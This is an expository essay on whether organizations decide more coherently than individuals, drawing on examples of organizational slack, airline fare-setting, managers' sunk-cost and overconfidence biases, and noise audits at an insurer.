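Suppose a company makes electric heaters. Customers order 500 a month from April to September and 1,500 a month from October to March, or 12,000 a year. The factory manager has won a promise of steady output of 1,000 a month, so that he doesn't have to lay people off each spring. The warehouse manager may hold no more than 2,000 heaters. The sales manager must fill every order.

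The company cannot meet all three targets. Winter orders total 9,000 heaters, but steady production yields only 6,000 over the winter, so the company would need 3,000 in stock at the end of September to fill every order. Nobody has to deal with this conflict in April, because the warehouse is empty.

| Months | Regular orders per month | Discount sales per month | Output per month | Stock at end of period |
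|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–July | 500 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| August–September | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| October–January | 1,500 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| February–March | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 | 0 |

In August the warehouse is full, so the company's problem is too much stock. It solves this by selling 1,000 heaters to a discount chain over two months at $40 each instead of the usual $50. By February the warehouse is empty, and the problem is unfilled orders. The factory now gives up its steady output and makes 1,000 extra heaters on overtime, at a cost of $45 each instead of the usual $35.

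The company has in effect sold 1,000 heaters at $40 and replaced them at $45, losing $5,000. Renting space for the extra stock at $1 per heater per month would have cost only $2,000, since the company would have had 500 heaters too many at the end of August, 1,000 at the end of September and 500 at the end of October. The choice would be coherent if the owners were willing to pay an extra $3,000 to keep the stock below 2,000 heaters, but nobody asked them. The discount appears in the sales department's accounts and the overtime in the factory's, and each was a reasonable response to that month's problem.

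The company can keep doing this because it has organizational slack, meaning resources beyond what it needs to keep its members cooperating. If its profit target is $140,000, this year's profit of $175,000 meets it comfortably and no one looks for waste. If a competitor forces the usual price down to $47, profit falls to $139,000 and the managers have a reason to look for savings. Replacing the August sale with rented storage would bring profit to $142,000, but they might cut the training budget first and stop there, because that also meets the target.

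Slack therefore weakens the pressure on firms to be coherent, because it helps them survive their mistakes. It also reduces conflict, since departments with enough money don't have to settle which of their projects matters more. The evidence for this second role is weaker than the theory suggests. *Content and process* describes research in which firms with more slack spend more on research and development, but notes that these studies usually don't refer to conflict directly. The theory is also hard to test because it doesn't specify when a firm will use its slack to reduce conflict and when it will use it to innovate.

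Sequential attention has better support. According to *Content and process*, several studies found that firms respond to poor results on a less important goal only when they are doing well on a more important one. This is more orderly than the heater company's practice of putting stock first in August and orders first in February. A firm that always puts filling orders ahead of limiting stock can rank its plans consistently.

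Gaba and Greve (2019) studied airlines' decisions to replace aircraft models with poor safety records, which is expensive. Airlines responded more strongly to safety problems when profits were low. This fits less neatly with the idea that managers attend to one goal at a time, because low profits might then be expected to distract them from safety. *Content and process* attributes this to the threat that both problems posed to the airline's survival, which led managers to give priority to whichever goal seemed essential to it.

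Firms can also keep conflicting goals apart by separating the people who hold them. At Motorola, head office and the division responsible for a new technology saw it as an opportunity, while an older division saw it as a threat. The two divisions competed for the same customers and for money from head office. *Content and process* summarizes Joseph and Wilson's (2018) finding that this conflict led Motorola to separate them, after which each could concentrate on its own technology. The company continued to back both divisions.

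### Predicting prices to the penny

Cyert and March tested part of their theory on one department of a large department store. They watched how its buyer set prices and wrote the rules into a computer program. For a standard item, the buyer divided the cost by 0.6 and rounded to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost the store $6 would sell for $9.95. For imported goods, the buyer divided the cost by 0.5, so an import that cost $6 would sell for about $12. Other rules covered special sales and unsold goods.

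The program then predicted prices the store had already set. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched to the penny. The program got 188 of 197 ordinary prices right (95%), 56 of 58 sale prices (97%) and 140 of 159 markdowns (88%).

These results are strong evidence that the department priced by routine. A buyer who followed the rules for ordinary prices didn't need to estimate how many customers would pay $9.95 or $10.95. But we can learn little from the test about the firm as a coalition, because one buyer applying one set of rules has no other department to disagree with. The test also doesn't show whether the rules were any good. A 40% margin might have been close to the most profitable one, and the store could have found it by trial and error.

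### Decisions without stable goals

Michael Cohen, March and Johan Olsen went further in 1972 with the garbage can model, which they developed with universities in mind. They described organizations whose members have unclear preferences, don't fully understand how their organization works, and come and go while decisions are being made. Problems, solutions and people arrive at different times, and a meeting is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. A committee that meets to choose a dean might spend the afternoon discussing parking because one of the people there has a plan for a new garage.

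In the garbage can model, what an organization decides depends heavily on timing. In computer simulations of the model, people often made a choice before anyone had attached a problem to it, or after its problems had moved to another meeting. Choices that solved problems were usually not the most common kind. The simulations show what would follow from the model's assumptions, but they don't measure how many organizations satisfy them. A manufacturer with monthly sales figures and a fixed production schedule probably fits the model much less well than a university does.

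### How an airline sets its fares

*Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2024) provides a much more detailed test, using comprehensive data and internal models from a large US airline. At this airline, separate departments supply the inputs to a pricing formula, whereas economists usually treat a price as the choice of a single decision-maker who knows everything the firm knows.

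The pricing department chooses a set of possible fares for each flight. The revenue management department forecasts demand. A rule of thumb called EMSRb (for "expected marginal seat revenue") then calculates from the fares and forecasts how many seats to sell at each fare. Walsh (2023), in *Researchers peer into the black box of airline pricing*, explains that airlines use this rule because it is fast enough to price hundreds of thousands of flights a day.

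With only two fares, the rule is simple. Suppose a flight has 100 seats, and the fares are $100 and $200. The airline should keep a seat for a late customer who will pay $200 as long as the chance of finding one is at least a half, because

0.5 × $200 = $100.

If the airline has a 50% chance of finding at least 40 such customers, it keeps 40 seats for them and offers the other 60 at $100. With more fares, EMSRb similarly compares each fare with an average of the higher ones.

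The formula can only choose among the fares it receives, and the pricing department's menu nearly always included one that was too low even by the airline's own estimates. Suppose 60 people would buy at $100 and 45 at $150. The lower fare brings in $6,000, while the higher one brings in $6,750 and leaves 15 more seats to sell, so no forecast of later demand could justify the $100 fare. Olivia Natan, one of the economists, told Walsh that the department chose its menu without using the airline's demand predictions.

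Revenue management erred in the other direction by routinely inflating its forecasts, which made the formula keep more seats for higher fares. If it forecast 55 late customers instead of 40, the airline would offer 45 seats instead of 60 at $100. At the real airline, the inflated forecasts removed roughly 60% of the underpriced tickets before customers saw them. One distortion partly corrected another, as in the heater company's sales forecasts.

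The formula also priced each flight separately, even though the best fare for one flight can depend on the fare for another. A traveler who finds the 8 a.m. flight too expensive, for example, may take the same airline's 11 a.m. flight. The formula also didn't directly use competitors' prices. The menu had few fares, with gaps that sometimes exceeded $100, so the airline often couldn't make a change it wanted. When it wanted to raise a fare by $100, about half the price of an average one-way ticket, it did so only about 20% of the time.

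The economists then simulated correcting these problems, and in the 2022 version of *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, correcting one team's biases alone had little effect on the market. The two-fare example shows how this can happen. If revenue management made its forecast accurate but pricing didn't change the fares, the airline would offer 15 more seats at a fare that was too low. The formula would still hold back too many seats for late customers if pricing replaced the $100 fare with $150 but revenue management kept inflating its forecast.

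Correcting and coordinating all the inputs would have a large effect. The airline would earn more and reallocate many of its seats. Business travelers would pay much higher fares and leisure travelers lower ones. (Average leisure fares can fall even if the cheapest fare rises, because many leisure travelers pay one of the fares above it.) However, the economists estimated that deadweight loss would increase in the markets they studied. Deadweight loss is the value lost when people who would pay more than the cost of a seat don't get one. The published version likewise finds that welfare would be lower if the airline set prices as a rational, single decision-maker.

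Hortaçsu and colleagues reject the model of a single decision-maker because it does not fit the airline's prices, while a model of departments deciding separately does. Their view of the departments seems to have changed. The 2022 version reported that teams did not optimally account for one another's biases. In the published version, the prices make sense given the airline's structure, and Natan describes the departments as choosing the best inputs they can when they are unable to coordinate. Training staff might improve the airline's prices if the 2022 description is right, but it would do little if each department is already doing its job well.

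Natan also suggested that the airline might keep some fares low to build loyalty or avoid attention from regulators. The low fares would then serve a goal that the simulation left out, and the airline might be more coherent than it looks. But this would not easily explain why revenue management inflated the forecasts, which removed most of the underpriced tickets.

It is less clear that the airline was wrong to divide the work. Natan said the economists' coordinated solution could not be implemented. If coordination is impossible, or costs more than the revenue it would add, separate departments may be the most profitable arrangement available, even though their decisions are inconsistent. Gibbons similarly sees many apparent failures of organizations as the best achievable response to conflicts that contracts can't settle.

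This evidence comes from one airline, although Natan regards its pricing system as representative of airlines worldwide. Some of the system's rigidity comes from outside the firm, because airlines sell through shared distribution systems that show every travel agent the same limited set of fares. Even an airline with a single pricing department would have gaps between its fares.

### When the single decision-maker is good enough

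Many economists would not have been troubled by these findings. Machlup, who defended the profit-maximizing model in his presidential address to the American Economic Association, argued that critics misunderstood its purpose. He compared it to a theory of how drivers overtake, which can predict that traffic will slow in fog but not whether a particular driver will. A behavioral theory of driving, he said, would have to study the family arguing in the car over whether to pass the truck. In the same way, economists can use the model to predict how an industry's prices will respond to a change in conditions without claiming that any one firm maximizes its profit.

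But Machlup added that the prediction works only when there are many cars on the road. With few, one has to study the drivers. Many air routes have only a few carriers, so airline pricing is the sort of case where he thought behavioral research would be needed. Economists also often infer a firm's market power from its prices by assuming, as the simpler model does, that one decision-maker chose them. Hortaçsu and colleagues point out that these estimates may be biased if departments set the prices separately.

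### Are organizations less unified than people?

The philosopher Daniel Little argues in *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* that disunity is the normal condition of organizations. A person forms beliefs, considers what to do and then acts, but in an organization different people do each of these things, and often several groups do the same one. A government in an international crisis has to combine assessments from intelligence, military and trade specialists, who use different methods and see different dangers. Interested parties inside and outside the organization try to influence what it believes, and its goals can change quickly as they gain or lose power. Even after it has made a plan, the people who carry it out may want to do something different.

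His most relevant point is that people generally try not to do two things when they know that one undermines the other, but organizations can easily do both because different officials choose them. Examples are the heater company's August sale and February overtime, and the airline's low fares and inflated forecasts.

However, Little compares organizations with a rather idealized person. Most of the people who chose between lotteries alone in Kuon and colleagues' experiment also contradicted themselves, and they probably didn't notice, just as the heater company's managers didn't. It would be fairer to compare how often people and organizations go wrong on the same problem. Little also suggests that no organizational design can guarantee consistent decisions, and he cites Arrow's theorem, though only as an analogy.

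A firm may also be steadier than its members because it acts by routine. In Augier's account, Cyert and March saw the firm as a system of rules that store its past experience and change when results disappoint. The department store's prices followed such rules so closely that a new buyer who learned them would have charged almost the same amounts. A person's choices may vary with mood or with how the options are described, but a rule such as dividing the cost by 0.6 gives the same answer every day. Cyert and March's test shows that the buyer had to make few decisions afresh, but it can't show that the store was more predictable than she was, because they didn't measure how consistently she chose in her own life.

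Routines can also keep conflict in check. People who follow an established procedure tacitly agree to do their part and set their disagreements aside. *Content and process* describes this as a truce, and reports that it can break down when a procedure has to serve several goals at once. Salvato and Rerup (2018) observed this in product development, where design and efficiency goals conflicted. The organization reduced the conflict by using a form of sequential attention, with routines that let people concentrate on one goal at a time.

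But predictable choices need not be coherent. The two departments that traded machine-hours through a broker were useful to him because they were perfectly predictable. The heater company has the same problem, since a discount chain that notices the August sale can wait for it instead of paying full price in July.

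## Do managers' biases show up in what their firms do?

The department store's buyer followed rules, so her own quirks had few chances to affect its prices. A chief executive has no comparable rules for deciding which companies to buy or when to sell them. These decisions are large and rare, and one person often dominates them, so they are a good place to look for the effects of personal bias.

If a firm's board, reviews and accounts filtered out its managers' biases, two companies in the same position would act alike whether the person in charge was cautious or overconfident. To test this, researchers need evidence of the bias that is separate from the decision they want to explain. It would be circular to call a chief executive overconfident because she buys too many companies and then explain the purchases by her overconfidence.

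### Holding on to expensive acquisitions

A sunk cost is money that has been spent and can't be recovered. Suppose a company paid $90 million for one subsidiary and $110 million for another, the two now have identical prospects, and a buyer offers $80 million for either. If the company sells the first and keeps the second because the second cost more, no single value for such a subsidiary justifies both decisions, just as no single value of a machine-hour justified both departments' trades.

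This mistake is hard to detect in ordinary records because a company that paid a high price for a business may have had good reasons to expect a lot from it, and those reasons would also justify keeping it. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) avoids this problem by studying price changes that happened after the buyer had committed to the purchase.

In a stock merger, the buyer pays with its own shares. Under a fixed exchange ratio, the merger agreement sets the number of shares but not their dollar value, and the merger closes about 105 days later on average. Suppose a company worth $700 million agrees to buy a target for two million of its shares, which trade at $50 each, so the target costs $100 million. The whole stock market then rises unexpectedly and the company's shares rise 9% with it, so the target now costs $109 million. Nobody at the company chose to pay the extra $9 million or learned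 anything about the target from the rise, and the company has as much cash as before.

Guenzel counted only the part of each price change that came from unexpected market-wide movements, because a company's own share price might move when investors learn something about the merger. He then divided the extra cost by the buyer's market value, which gives about 1.3% in the example.

He searched news reports and company filings and identified 279 businesses that US companies had bought under fixed exchange ratios since 1980 and later sold. He matched each with a similar acquisition that the buyer had not sold. Half of the acquisitions cost more than $99 million.

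When the price rose by about as much as in the example (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of cost changes), companies later sold their acquisitions at a rate 8 to 9% lower. Financial distress in the acquired business's industry had a much larger effect, raising the rate by nearly 50%. A 10-point drop in the buyer's stock return over the previous year had a smaller effect than the sunk cost, raising the rate by about 5%.

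A rising market might also make companies keep their acquisitions for other reasons, such as better business conditions. Guenzel therefore ran two placebo tests, using market movements that could not have changed the price. Movements in the three months after completion had almost no relation to later sales of the acquired businesses, and the slight relation ran in the opposite direction. The second test used mergers whose agreements fix the price in dollars and adjust the number of shares. Market movements before completion did not predict later sales in these deals either, although he had only 91 of them and could have missed a small effect.

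The price stays the same in both placebo tests, so they can't rule out that a higher price changes something else about the buyer, such as its later investment. But the main result held after adjustments for the buyer's debt, performance and access to funds. There is also little sign that the result arose because buyers with doubts about a target walked away when the price rose, leaving only the enthusiasts. Few buyers withdrew after the market had gone up, and dropping the deals most likely to collapse made little difference to the result.

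### What changes when the chief executive leaves

In 57% of the acquisitions that companies later sold, the chief executive who made the purchase had left the post before the sale. While that person was in charge, the same increase in cost reduced the rate of sale by 13%. After a successor took over, the reduction was 7%, which was statistically significant in some versions of the analysis but not others.

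Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the person who made the deal. Some of it may come from the firm, since directors and division heads who approved the purchase often stay on, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell. Unlike an individual, a firm can at least pass the decision to someone who did not make the original purchase.

Guenzel cites a survey in which chief executives said they decide on mergers "in relative isolation." This helps explain why their biases affect what the firm does, but it also limits how far the result applies to other decisions. A company might filter out more bias when it sets production levels or approves a new machine than when it sells a subsidiary.

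The effect was also larger in companies with easy access to funds, at about 13%, than in companies without it, at 6%. This fits Cyert and March's view of organizational slack, because a company that is short of money may have to sell a disappointing business whatever its chief executive feels about the purchase.

Career incentives are another possible explanation. A chief executive who does not care about sunk costs might still keep a business she bought at a high price if selling it would make her look like a bad judge of acquisitions. If so, the effect should be strongest among younger executives, who have longer careers to protect, but Guenzel found no sign of this.

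He did find a stronger effect in small companies than in large ones. For acquiring chief executives, it was about 16% in the smallest quarter of companies and 8% in the largest. He takes company size as a rough measure of the executive's sophistication, and supports this by showing that executives of larger companies had more often attended top universities. But large companies also have more analysts and lawyers to question a decision, which could filter out bias and produce the same pattern. The groups are small, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

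Whether this behavior is incoherent depends on whose goals one considers. In Guenzel's model, selling a business hurts the manager in proportion to what the firm paid for it. If the proportion is 5%, she will sell a business bought for $100 million only if keeping it would cost the firm more than $5 million. For a business bought for $120 million, the threshold is $6 million. She might be consistent in pursuing this mix of profit and her own comfort. But if the firm's aim is to increase its value, the price it once paid should not affect whether it sells.

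The evidence of lost profit is weaker than the evidence of inconsistency. Guenzel did not have the subsidiaries' cash flows, so he estimated when companies would have sold if the price had not risen. By this estimate, they sold 87 days late on average, though half the sales were no more than 38 days late. During the delay, the companies' shares underperformed their industries by 3.9%. Waiting may have caused some of this gap, but poor performance may also have pushed the companies into selling.

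### Chief executives who bet on themselves

Overconfidence is a different kind of bias, because a manager who overrates her own projects can act on that inaccurate belief with complete consistency. Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, looked for signs of this belief in executives' private finances, using data on 477 large US companies between 1980 and 1994.

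Chief executives receive much of their pay in shares and in options, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed price. They can't sell these options, and their future earnings also depend on the company's success. A cautious executive should therefore use valuable options early, sell the shares and spread the money over other investments. The options usually lasted ten years and could be used in full by the fifth, yet 85 of 661 chief executives held options until the final year. For the median option held this long, the share price was 253% above the fixed price, so an executive with the right to buy a share at $100 could have sold it for $353. Malmendier and Tate classified these executives as overconfident.

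A chief executive's optimism can affect her firm's investment by making its shares look underpriced to her. Suppose she believes shares trading at $100 are worth $125. Issuing shares to pay for a factory then looks to her like selling them at a 20% discount, so she waits until the company has enough cash. When it has plenty, she builds even factories that a more realistic manager would reject. The company's investment therefore depends heavily on its cash, even if its opportunities haven't changed. Malmendier and Tate found that investment followed cash more closely under overconfident executives, especially in companies that would have had to issue shares to raise more money.

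*Who makes acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2008) applied the same approach to mergers, using 394 of the companies. The odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher under an overconfident chief executive. If other executives made acquisitions in 10 years out of every 100, overconfident ones would do so in about 15. Investors also liked their deals less, with the buyer's shares losing an average of 0.90% over the three days around the announcement, compared with 0.12% for other executives. For a company worth $10 billion, these are losses of $90 million and $12 million.

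Good news that investors didn't have also seems unlikely to explain why executives held on to their options. Executives with such news should profit from waiting, but those who kept valuable options past the fifth year did better than they would have in the S&P 500 only 45.86% of the time. Executives who had waited before were also more likely to wait again, though good private news should come and go. A taste for risk could explain the options, but it does not easily explain why these executives preferred to pay for mergers in cash and to buy companies in unrelated industries. As a check, Malmendier and Tate built a second measure from the number of press articles that called an executive "confident" or "optimistic" and the number that used words such as "cautious" or "frugal," and it gave similar results.

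This evidence is still less secure than the evidence on sunk costs, because nothing as random as a market movement determined which companies had confident executives and which had cautious ones. A company that already planned to expand by acquisition might have looked for a confident leader. Executives who hold options too long might also differ from others in ability. The comparisons show that managers' beliefs and their firms' actions are correlated, but it is less clear which came first.

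### Forecasts that are right on average

Managers' everyday forecasts contain subtler errors. Barrero (2019), in *The Micro and Macro of Managerial Beliefs*, used a confidential monthly survey of US managers run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. Nearly 70% of the panel were finance chiefs or held other finance posts, and most of the rest were chief executives or owners. Each manager gave five possible figures for their firm's sales growth over the next year, with a probability for each.

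Suppose a manager gives possible growth rates of −6%, −1%, 4%, 9% and 14%, with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. Her forecast is the weighted average, 4%. Her answers also imply that she expects to be off by 4 percentage points on average. Barrero found that managers' answers implied an average error of about 4 points, but their actual average error was about 18.

Managers overestimated how long current conditions would last. For each extra percentage point of sales growth at the time of the survey, they overestimated the next year's growth by a further 0.2 points, so a manager whose firm was growing 10 points faster than another's would tend to err by 2 points more on the high side. Managers of shrinking firms tended to be too pessimistic. Because the two errors largely canceled out, forecasts did not exceed actual growth on average, and a board that checked only the average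 would miss the bias.

A manager who makes these errors can be entirely coherent, since her five probabilities can add up to 100% and her hiring can follow from them. This sets her apart from the finance chiefs in Giustinelli and Rossi's study whose sales and investment forecasts were inconsistent with each other.

Managers make this error about the stock market as well as their own firms. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey asked finance chiefs for ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the return on the S&P 500. If the executives were well calibrated, about four in five of those ranges would contain the return. Barrero reports that the ranges were too narrow because the executives underestimated how much the index varies. No finance chief controls the S&P 500, so it is hard to attribute this error to an exaggerated sense of control.

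In Barrero's survey, managers' hiring plans matched their beliefs, so their errors probably affect what their firms do. A manager who mistakes one good quarter for a lasting improvement hires too many people and later has to let some go. Barrero modeled firms that face the costs of this hiring and firing, and estimated that replacing a typical manager with one who had accurate beliefs would raise the firm's value by 2.1%. This figure depends on the model's assumptions, since he did not observe firms before and after such a change.

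The survey also provides some evidence that managers' incentives are not to blame. Answers were confidential, so managers had little to gain by distorting them. The biases were about equally large in private and publicly traded companies. They were also about as large in companies whose chief executive was a major shareholder or belonged to a major shareholding family, although owners have a strong reason to forecast well because they lose their own money through bad hiring.

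### Why companies keep biased executives

Guenzel and Malmendier (2020), in *Behavioral Corporate Finance*, review research on each stage of a chief executive's career and argue that companies do not reliably remove bias through hiring, training or firing.

At the first stage, appointment, competition for promotion can favor overconfident managers, as a model by Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor shows. Suppose ten careful managers run projects that each earn $5 million. Ten overconfident managers, who underestimate risk, run projects that each have an even chance of earning $12 million or losing $2 million, which also averages $5 million. If the board promotes the manager with the best result, it will almost certainly choose an overconfident one, because at least one of the ten risky projects is very likely to succeed. The board's choice is reasonable, because it can't see how much risk each manager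 took and results are its best evidence of ability.

Once in office, chief executives have few chances to learn. Most make only a few large acquisitions and can't easily tell what would have happened without them. People also tend to credit themselves for successes and blame circumstances for failures. Guenzel and Malmendier give the example of Airbus, which decided in 2019 to stop making its A380 airliner after spending $25 billion on an aircraft that never made a profit. They suggest that overconfidence, sunk costs or envy of Boeing's jumbo jet may have delayed the decision, but so may empire-building or rational concern for careers. If researchers can't tell these causes apart afterwards, the managers involved may have trouble learning from what happened.

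Boards face the same difficulty when they decide whether to dismiss someone, but there is less evidence about this last stage. Guenzel and Malmendier call it "plausible" that the people who evaluate chief executives are biased, and ask for more research on how boards judge performance. They also describe a study in which overconfident chief executives invested less and paid out more in dividends after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on how US companies are governed, which suggests that oversight can help.

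The argument shows why biased executives can keep their jobs, but it does not show that companies select and dismiss them no better than chance. Its account of appointments, in particular, relies on models of what boards would do under certain assumptions. If those models are right, chief executives may be more overconfident than the people they manage. A firm that merely reproduced its leader's judgment would then be less accurate than one run by an employee picked at random.

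### When shareholders want a bold manager

A company may also appoint an overconfident chief executive on purpose. Managers have more of their wealth tied up in the company than most shareholders do, so they may turn down risky projects that shareholders would like. Suppose a project has an even chance of earning $30 million or losing $20 million. Shareholders with many other investments would welcome its average profit of $5 million, but a cautious executive might reject the project for fear of losing her job. An executive who mistakenly thinks the chance of success is 70% may accept it, as the shareholders want.

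Guenzel and Malmendier report evidence that boldness has benefits. In one study, companies with overconfident chief executives spent 27% more on research and development relative to their assets, and their patents received 11 to 40% more citations. Innovation increased mainly in innovative industries, where companies have more to gain from risky projects.

This weakens the inference from biased managers to incoherent firms. Owners who appoint a bold executive for her inventions may knowingly accept that she will also make some bad mergers. Their choice would be coherent, even though some of the firm's acquisitions look like mistakes when considered separately. But these owners would still want to restrain her when she tries to buy another company, and the stock market's reaction suggests that many boards restrain such executives too little. The explanation also fits the evidence on sunk costs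 poorly. Shareholders might value persistence in general, but they have no obvious reason to want more of it when the stock market happens to rise between a merger's agreement and its completion.

### The same person inside and outside the firm

These studies show that companies do not remove all of their managers' biases. They don't show how much companies remove, because that depends on what the same managers would do on their own. If a chief executive investing her own money would have been 30% less likely to sell a business after its price had risen, the 13% effect in Guenzel's companies would mean that the firm had removed more than half of her bias. If she would have been only 5% less likely to sell, the firm would have made her bias worse.

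Research on sunk costs outside companies does not supply this figure. Guenzel mentions a well-known experiment in which theatergoers who had received a smaller discount on their season tickets went to more plays. That experiment studied different people making a different kind of choice, and its result can't be converted into a percentage of subsidiaries sold.

Malmendier and Tate came closer by comparing executives' private investments with their firms' decisions. But they used the investments to sort executives into groups, not to measure the same error in both kinds of decision. The investments were also in the executives' own companies, so they were not independent of the executives' work there.

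A study by Henrik Cronqvist and colleagues, which Guenzel and Malmendier describe, found that chief executives who borrowed more in their private lives tended to run companies that borrowed more. The executives may have imposed their preferences on the firm, or companies may choose people whose attitude to debt suits them, since an executive's private borrowing also predicted the next chief executive's. A taste for debt is not in itself a mistake, so the study can't show whether the companies were more consistent than the people who ran them.

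## Do reviews and decision procedures correct individual errors?

A company can change the steps its managers follow to reach a decision, even if it can't rid them of their biases. In McKinsey's *What I learned from Daniel Kahneman*, the consultant Tim Koller recalls asking Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgment, whether there was any hope for organizations if people don't behave rationally. "I'm much more optimistic about organizations than individuals," Kahneman replied, because organizations can put systems in place to help.

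In 1998, Chip Heath, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman used the term "cognitive repair" for an organizational practice that compensates for a predictable error in individual judgment. Chicago Booth's *Not Beyond Repair*, which describes their work, quotes a skeptic who asked, "If we are so stupid, how did we get to the moon?" They answered that an organization, NASA, got there, rather than any individual. Many of their examples are simple. Traders on Wall Street warn one another not to confuse brains and a bull market, which reminds anyone who has made money that most other people have too. At the tire maker Bridgestone, groups of up to a dozen people from different parts of a factory spend a few hours watching others work. One group found 63 potential dangers with a new machine in four hours.

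Heath and his colleagues expected the most successful repairs to be simple, specific to one kind of work and invented by the people who do it. They also warned that organizations can make some problems much worse by intervening. Their catalog is a collection of promising examples, so it can't show how often such repairs work.

Some economists expect firms to correct costly errors because they lose money if they don't, but a firm can respond to a loss only if somebody notices it. Wright (2011), in *Debiasing*, argues that firms and markets at least reduce individual biases that lower profits, and that regulators have no comparable incentive.

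### Four procedures

A checklist helps prevent errors caused by forgetting and inattention. A mechanic who knows how to inspect a car may still skip the brakes on a busy afternoon. The list reminds him of each step, and a supervisor who collects it can see which steps he claims to have done.

Independent estimates deal with random error and with people's tendency to follow whoever speaks first. Suppose several engineers estimate the cost of a new plant. All of them tend to be too low by the same amount, *b*, and each also makes a random error with a standard deviation of *s*. If *n* engineers write down their estimates without talking to each other, the typical error (the root mean square) of their average is

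√(*b*² + *s*²/*n*).

If the shared error *b* is $3 million and the individual error *s* is $4 million, one engineer is typically off by $5 million and the average of four is off by about $3.6 million. Asking more engineers won't bring the typical error below $3 million, because averaging doesn't remove a mistake that everyone makes. If three of the four repeat the first one's figure, their average is no more accurate than a single estimate. The engineers can still discuss the plant afterwards, but in the laboratory, discussion helped most when one member could prove the right answer, and nobody can prove what a plant will cost.

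Forecasts based on comparable past projects correct for optimism. Kahneman told the World Economic Forum (2024) that people are probably too optimistic about anything they really want to do. Suppose a team plans a warehouse in detail and expects to finish in 12 months, but the company's last ten warehouses took a median of 18. The forecast should start at 18 months and change only if the team can explain what makes this warehouse different. The past figures reflect strikes, late permits and other delays that the team couldn't have listed in advance. The method depends on an honest choice of comparisons, since a team that wants approval can leave out the three slowest warehouses.

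A review after completion deals with two errors people make when learning from results. Managers tend to take too much credit for successes, and people often stop looking for a cause once they have found a plausible one. A written forecast makes the first error harder, because a manager can't easily claim to have expected the result all along. Toyota's practice of asking "why?" five times is meant to prevent the second. Suppose a machine stops because a fuse blew, the fuse blew because of an overload, the overload came from a poorly lubricated bearing, and the bearing was dry because a pump had failed. Someone who stopped at the first answer would replace the fuse, and the new one would soon blow too.

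Only some of these procedures make a firm more coherent. A team that always wrongly expects warehouses to take 12 months is already consistent, so the past records improve its accuracy but not its consistency. Independent estimates can improve both, and can also reveal how inconsistent a firm has been.

### One policy, two prices

In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgments that should be the same. They describe an insurance company where nobody had known about this inconsistency. The company wrote realistic descriptions of routine but expensive cases, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud, and asked its underwriters to price them. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem*, 48 underwriters took part.

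Kahneman explains the measure in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). It is the difference between any two underwriters' prices divided by the average of the two, so prices of $9,500 and $10,500 differ by 10%. The company's executives expected a difference of about 10%, which was also the median answer when the researchers asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much expert judgments vary. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021) reports that the actual median difference between underwriters was 55%, the difference between prices of $7,250 and $12,750. Among the company's claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, the median difference was 43%.

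No single valuation of the risk can justify both prices, and the errors don't cancel out in the company's accounts. Suppose the policy costs the company $9,000 on average and competitors charge $10,000. Customers will accept the quote of $7,250, and the company will lose $1,750. They will refuse the quote of $12,750, so the company will miss a sale that could have earned $1,000 at the competitors' price. The average quote is exactly $10,000, yet the company loses money. One senior executive estimated the annual cost of noise in underwriting at hundreds of millions of dollars, but the audit did not measure it.

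Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish three sources of noise. Some underwriters are stricter than others in general, some react differently to particular cases, and the same underwriter may give a different answer on another day. Only the last makes an underwriter disagree with herself, but a company that gives each case to whoever is free suffers from all three. Unless it coordinates its underwriters, it will be at best as consistent as a typical one of them, and usually less. The optimistic view predicts the opposite, but individuals can be very inconsistent too. An excerpt from their book in Marketplace's *When noise influences decision making* (2021) mentions software developers whose estimates of the time needed for the same task, made on two separate days, differed by 71% on average.

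The insurer could have averaged several independent prices for each policy. If the underwriters' errors are independent, averaging four prices would roughly halve the typical difference, to about 28%. Reaching the 10% that executives expected would take about 30 underwriters per policy, which few insurers could afford. A fixed pricing formula would remove the differences and cost much less to use, but like the department store's rules, it could be consistent and still set bad prices.

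### Why nobody noticed

An insurer normally sends each case to one underwriter, so nobody sees the price another would have set. The underwriters also never learn whether a particular premium was right. In a 2022 interview in Issues in Science and Technology, *Try to Design an Approach to Making a Judgment*, Kahneman said that they grow more confident anyway because they begin to agree with their own earlier decisions. An underwriter who has charged too little for ten years may take the consistency of those prices as evidence that they are right.

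People also assume that others see a case much as they do, which LSE's *Book Review* (2022) of *Noise* calls the "illusion of agreement." Meetings can strengthen this illusion. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes colleagues who would give very different inflation forecasts if they wrote them down separately, but move toward the boss's figure if she speaks first. Kahneman adds that one person usually prepares the material for a case conference, which gives everyone else something to agree with. The consensus recorded in the minutes may therefore not have existed before the meeting.

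Kahneman said that many organizations have information about their noise but avoid examining it, because it makes people look bad and they don't know how to intervene. The audit is therefore hard to reconcile with Wright's argument. The insurer had a strong financial reason to correct the problem, but its losses were spread over thousands of policies, and each loss could be mistaken for bad luck.

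### What experiments have tested

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviews 100 experiments from 62 articles published between 1986 and 2022, and separates two approaches to reducing bias. Debiasing tries to change how people think, through training, warnings or feedback. Choice architecture changes the decision itself or how people receive information about it, so that they are less likely to choose the biased option even if they think as they did before.

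| | Experiments | In the laboratory | In the field | Online | On group decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiasing | 32 | 23 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Choice architecture | 62 | 24 | 22 | 16 | 0 |
| Both combined | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

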